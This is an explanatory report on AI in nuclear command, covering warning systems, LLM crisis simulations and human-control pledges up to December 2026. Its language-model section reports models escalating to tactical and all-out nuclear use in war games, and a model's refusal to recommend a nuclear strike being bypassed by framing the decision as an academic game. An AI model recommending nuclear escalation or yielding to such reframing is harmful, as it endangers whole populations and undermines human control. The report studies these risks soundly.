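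The experts thought intelligence agencies would probably expose the fakes before anyone used a nuclear weapon. They also expected that few groups would have both the skill to make a convincing video and the means to spread it. Making one now takes much less skill, because AI tools can produce realistic video cheaply. Participants from India and Pakistan were particularly worried that some governments would be less prepared than others, since a crisis could start if even one government believed a fake.

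### Deliberate escalation

A government could also decide to use nuclear weapons because of an AI prediction. This would be deliberate escalation, an action intended to take a conflict across a recognised threshold. In one of SIPRI's scenarios, a program finds patterns in intelligence data that suggest an enemy is preparing a surprise attack, and the government strikes first.

Such a program would also lack real cases to learn from, because nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945. Its makers would have to use war games, so the program would learn their assumptions about how the enemy behaves, including their national biases. They would also struggle to test it, because a program that had predicted "no attack" every day since 1946 would have a perfect record even if it couldn't recognise a real attack.

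Workshop participants doubted that a government would start a nuclear war on such a prediction alone. It would probably look for confirmation from human sources or wait until its sensors detected a launch. But a bad prediction could still make leaders expect an attack, and they might then believe a false alarm they would otherwise have dismissed (see the last row of the table).

Several participants found it more plausible that a state would use nuclear weapons because it was losing a conventional war to an enemy with better AI. North Korea, for example, might see no other way to do serious damage. AI would be only one cause of the imbalance, and the two states would already be at war or in a severe crisis.

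Automation could also make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation. It becomes more believable if the leader has handed the decision to a machine and can no longer back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* by asking British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

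The survey's respondents faced no real danger and, unlike a real government, didn't have to work out whether the automated system existed. Still, the experiment suggests that a state might automate its nuclear weapons to get its way in a conventional war, as well as to guarantee retaliation. To make the threat believable, the state would have to give up the human judgement that caught the false alarm in 1983.

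### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are adopting large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that summarises a crisis or drafts a list of options could influence the people who make nuclear decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that nobody proposes to let the models make these decisions themselves.

Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without telling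 the opponent.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and accidents escalated GPT-5.2's drastic choices to that level in the other two. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

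GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying if real crises leave less and less time, but the comparison isn't exact. A deadline in the game was the turn after which a loss became final, while a leader who receives a missile warning has little time to think.

The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more escalatory action on a turn generally gained territory. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as highly tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games for comparison, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly. Real leaders have allies and advisers, and they know that they and their families could die. The results are therefore poor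 evidence of how governments would act.

A different test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and collected about 380,000 answers. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. They chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

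These were single questions, so the models didn't have to deal with the results of an earlier choice or respond to an opponent. They also couldn't negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues say their test does not approximate real use, and they have no answers from human experts to compare with the models'. They mention an earlier war game about the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

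The models often gave different answers to the same question, which may be the most useful finding for anyone who wants a model's advice. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), although some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

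A model's advice can depend on the language and framing of the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where two fictional countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A military user could therefore get past a model's refusal unintentionally by describing a real crisis as an exercise.

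## Which safeguards follow, and which have governments adopted?

Boulanin and colleagues discuss safeguards at length in the last two chapters of their 2020 report. They sort the dangers into three levels because different people have to deal with each. The broadest level covers weaknesses of AI in general, such as unpredictable behaviour and software that an attacker can fool. Governments can't fix these without the companies and universities that develop the technology. The second level covers the dangers of military AI, including faster wars, rivals who misread each other, and armed groups that get the same tools. The narrowest level covers AI in and around nuclear weapons, where the nuclear-armed states have to act. Progress at one level can help at another. If engineers found a reliable way to test machine learning, for example, a missile warning centre could use it too.

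### Lessons from past incidents

Boulanin and colleagues drew three lessons from past accidents and near misses with automated systems.

One safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, which here means that a system cannot complete a nuclear launch unless a person acts first. Petrov's decision in 1983 is the usual example. For engineers, this means separating the early-warning system from the system that sends launch orders, with people as the only link between them. A false alarm then cannot lead to a launch unless someone passes it on. For commanders, it means that people make the final judgement about what the warning data show, and that only people can authorise a launch.

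Human supervision alone is not enough. Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were supervising the system. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want armed forces to test each new system until they know its limits, and to measure how well operators follow the situation when using its screens and controls. Operators also need thorough training, and automation often increases that need. Military commands can add another safeguard by spreading a decision over several people.

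The last lesson is never to launch because of a single source of information. Warning systems should use several kinds of sensor and several algorithms that check each other. If the algorithms use machine learning, engineers should train them on different data. Trained analysts and human sources should then confirm the result. Boulanin and colleagues also hoped AI would help by combining data from many sources, but an officer who sees only the combined result is again relying on a single source.

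They added that, as a precaution, states should keep machine learning, the newer technology, out of the most critical parts of their nuclear forces, above all command and control, until there is a reliable way to test it. Meanwhile, states could fund research on testing and on software that people can understand, and bring the software's designers together with the officers who would use it.

### Unilateral steps, treaties and the options in between

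A government can adopt all these measures by itself. Boulanin and colleagues saw this as their main advantage, because unilateral steps can be quick and take effect directly. But a later government can easily reverse them, and rivals may do something different or nothing. A treaty carries more authority, but it may take decades to negotiate, and states may agree only on the few measures that none of them opposes.

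Boulanin and colleagues thought confidence-building measures were a useful compromise. These are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. A state could publish its policy on military AI, name an official whom other governments can contact about it, or announce exercises and seabed surveys in advance. If the allies in the imagined scenario near Murmansk had announced their drone's mission, Russia would have had less reason to fear an attack.

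The report ends with four recommendations. Governments and experts should first get a realistic picture of the risks and agree on definitions. States should be more open about their AI plans, including how they keep people in control. They should also work together on shared problems, such as testing and finding a way for underwater craft to identify themselves as friend or foe. Finally, they should discuss concrete limits, such as a ban on fully automated nuclear command, limits on where surveillance drones may go, and a promise not to use AI to attack nuclear command networks.

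Boulanin and colleagues would also have liked every nuclear power to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia and the United States to take their nuclear weapons off high alert. They considered both unrealistic at the time, and some Russian and American workshop participants did not agree that universal no-first-use promises would be good for stability. Participants generally thought it was too early for a new arms control agreement on AI, though full automation of nuclear command made all of them uncomfortable.

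### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. They made the pledge in a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The US *Nuclear Posture Review*, which the Pentagon published in October 2022, a few weeks before the podcast episode, contains a similar promise about the president's decisions. These are statements of policy, and no treaty obliges the three governments to keep them.

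China joined in two years later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. The promise was still only political, and it was narrower than the one from 2022 because it covers only the decision itself, not the actions that inform it.

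In the United States, Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 financial year makes it national policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checks that an order is genuine and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes the provision as a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban with penalties. Encode, which lobbied for the provision, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

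Boulanin and colleagues thought the only promising UN forum was the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Mexico brought a draft on AI in nuclear command to that committee in 2025, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution isn't legally binding, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

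No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. Pakistan complained that it left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them. The three Western governments had already promised human control, so their votes are poor evidence that they want to automate a launch. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding resolution to create expectations about their conduct.

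Russia's position is harder to infer from the vote, because Russia objected to the forum. It argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the issue among themselves before the Assembly did, which doesn't show what it would accept in another forum. The resolution mentions declarations by the United States, China, France and Britain, but none by Russia. This gap is serious because Russia keeps weapons ready to launch within minutes and inherited Perimetr.

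### The Trump–Xi talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington on 24 September 2026. Their governments then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The wording is almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where China writes "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons.

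Lora Saalman and Fei Su, who both worked on the 2020 report, write in SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) that trade officials and company executives had a larger role than at Biden's meetings with Xi, where diplomats dominated. This change may help with accidents involving commercial AI, but the armed forces run nuclear command.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement he described would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but human involvement in a decision is a weaker requirement than human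 control.

The evidence for the agreement is also thin, since the Reuters report is based on Bessent's interview. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. For now, the Lima statement is the two countries' clearest shared commitment on nuclear weapons.

Formal arms control has meanwhile weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. In May, the NPT review conference also ended without an agreed document. Perry World House doubts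 that a model built for two superpowers can work for three. It sees AI as one of the more promising subjects for new agreements because governments are already worried about it.

| Recommendation from 2020 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Raise awareness | The subject is on the UN General Assembly's agenda, and American and Chinese experts discuss it |
| Increase transparency | Four nuclear powers have promised human control, but states disclose very little about their command systems |
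| Solve problems together | The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| Agree on limits | There are political promises, but no treaty and no known pledge from Russia |

### What counts as human control

A state could keep most of these promises and still leave much of the judgement to software. Suppose satellites detect flashes over an enemy's missile fields during a crisis. A program combines this with radar and intelligence data, puts the chance of an attack at 97%, and recommends a launch. The president has six minutes to decide, knows only what the program has reported about the attack, and agrees. A person has still made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, and officers carry it out through "positive human actions", as in the US law.

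The 2022 pledge might rule this out because it also covers actions that inform the decision. That depends on what "involvement" means, since an officer who watches the program run might count as involved. The UN resolution covers the whole command system but doesn't define control or oversight. Mennesson and Harjani list both definitions among the questions states still have to settle.

Leaders have depended on computers for warning since the Cold War, so requiring that they see only what a person has worked out by hand would be unrealistic. It is more useful to ask whether somebody has the means and the time to check the program's answer against evidence it has not processed. The officers who dismissed the November 1979 false alarm could do this because they had the raw satellite and radar data.

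Exercises could show whether such checks work. If planners secretly inserted 20 false alarms and the crews accepted 19 as real, human review would be adding very little. A government could keep the results secret and still share the method with its rivals.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security nonprofit, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams argued in September 2026 that the reviews must now account for AI, because earlier ones may have assumed that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement is central to decisions. She also warned that developers of the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations,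 and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. So a review team would need both kinds of expertise.

American and Chinese security experts have proposed measures for a different problem. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their scenario, in which AI software disrupts nuclear command or starts a cyberattack on its own, and one government has only minutes to work out whether the other is responsible. A promise to keep people in charge of launches would not prevent this. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, the experts' proposals include putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over serious cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The two governments announced their incident channel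 about a week later, though they were probably already negotiating it.

### Can anyone check?

Boulanin and colleagues thought states might agree to ban fully automated nuclear command, but they expected verification to be a problem. Inspectors would have to read the code to be sure a system had no automatic mode, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. States keep the code secret partly for safety, since details that would reassure a rival could also help it attack the system.

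Even full access would not be enough, because the owner could install different software after the inspectors left, and reading the code of a machine-learning system may not reveal how it will behave. Inspectors would also have to find out how much the officers rely on the software, which depends on their training, their habits and how much time they have.

Boulanin and colleagues therefore suggested that a ban might have to operate without verification, as the 1972 convention against biological weapons does. Such a ban could still help, because governments have their own reasons to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake. It would be least effective for governments that fear a first strike, because they have the most reason to automate.

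Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI in general. It argues that an agreement could stay relevant for years because armed forces absorb AI slowly, and that their pace matters more than the pace of AI progress. Because much of the technology comes from private companies, some of the standards and testing methods are already public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without revealing a secret program.

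Public standards would help states agree on what counts as a good test, but a rival still couldn't verify that a warning centre had passed one. Reliance on AI in warning may be even harder to detect than an automated launch system. A state that automates retaliation to deter an attack has some reason to tell its enemies, although the Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret. But if officers have gradually stopped checking their warning software, their state has no such reason to disclose it and may not know it has happened.
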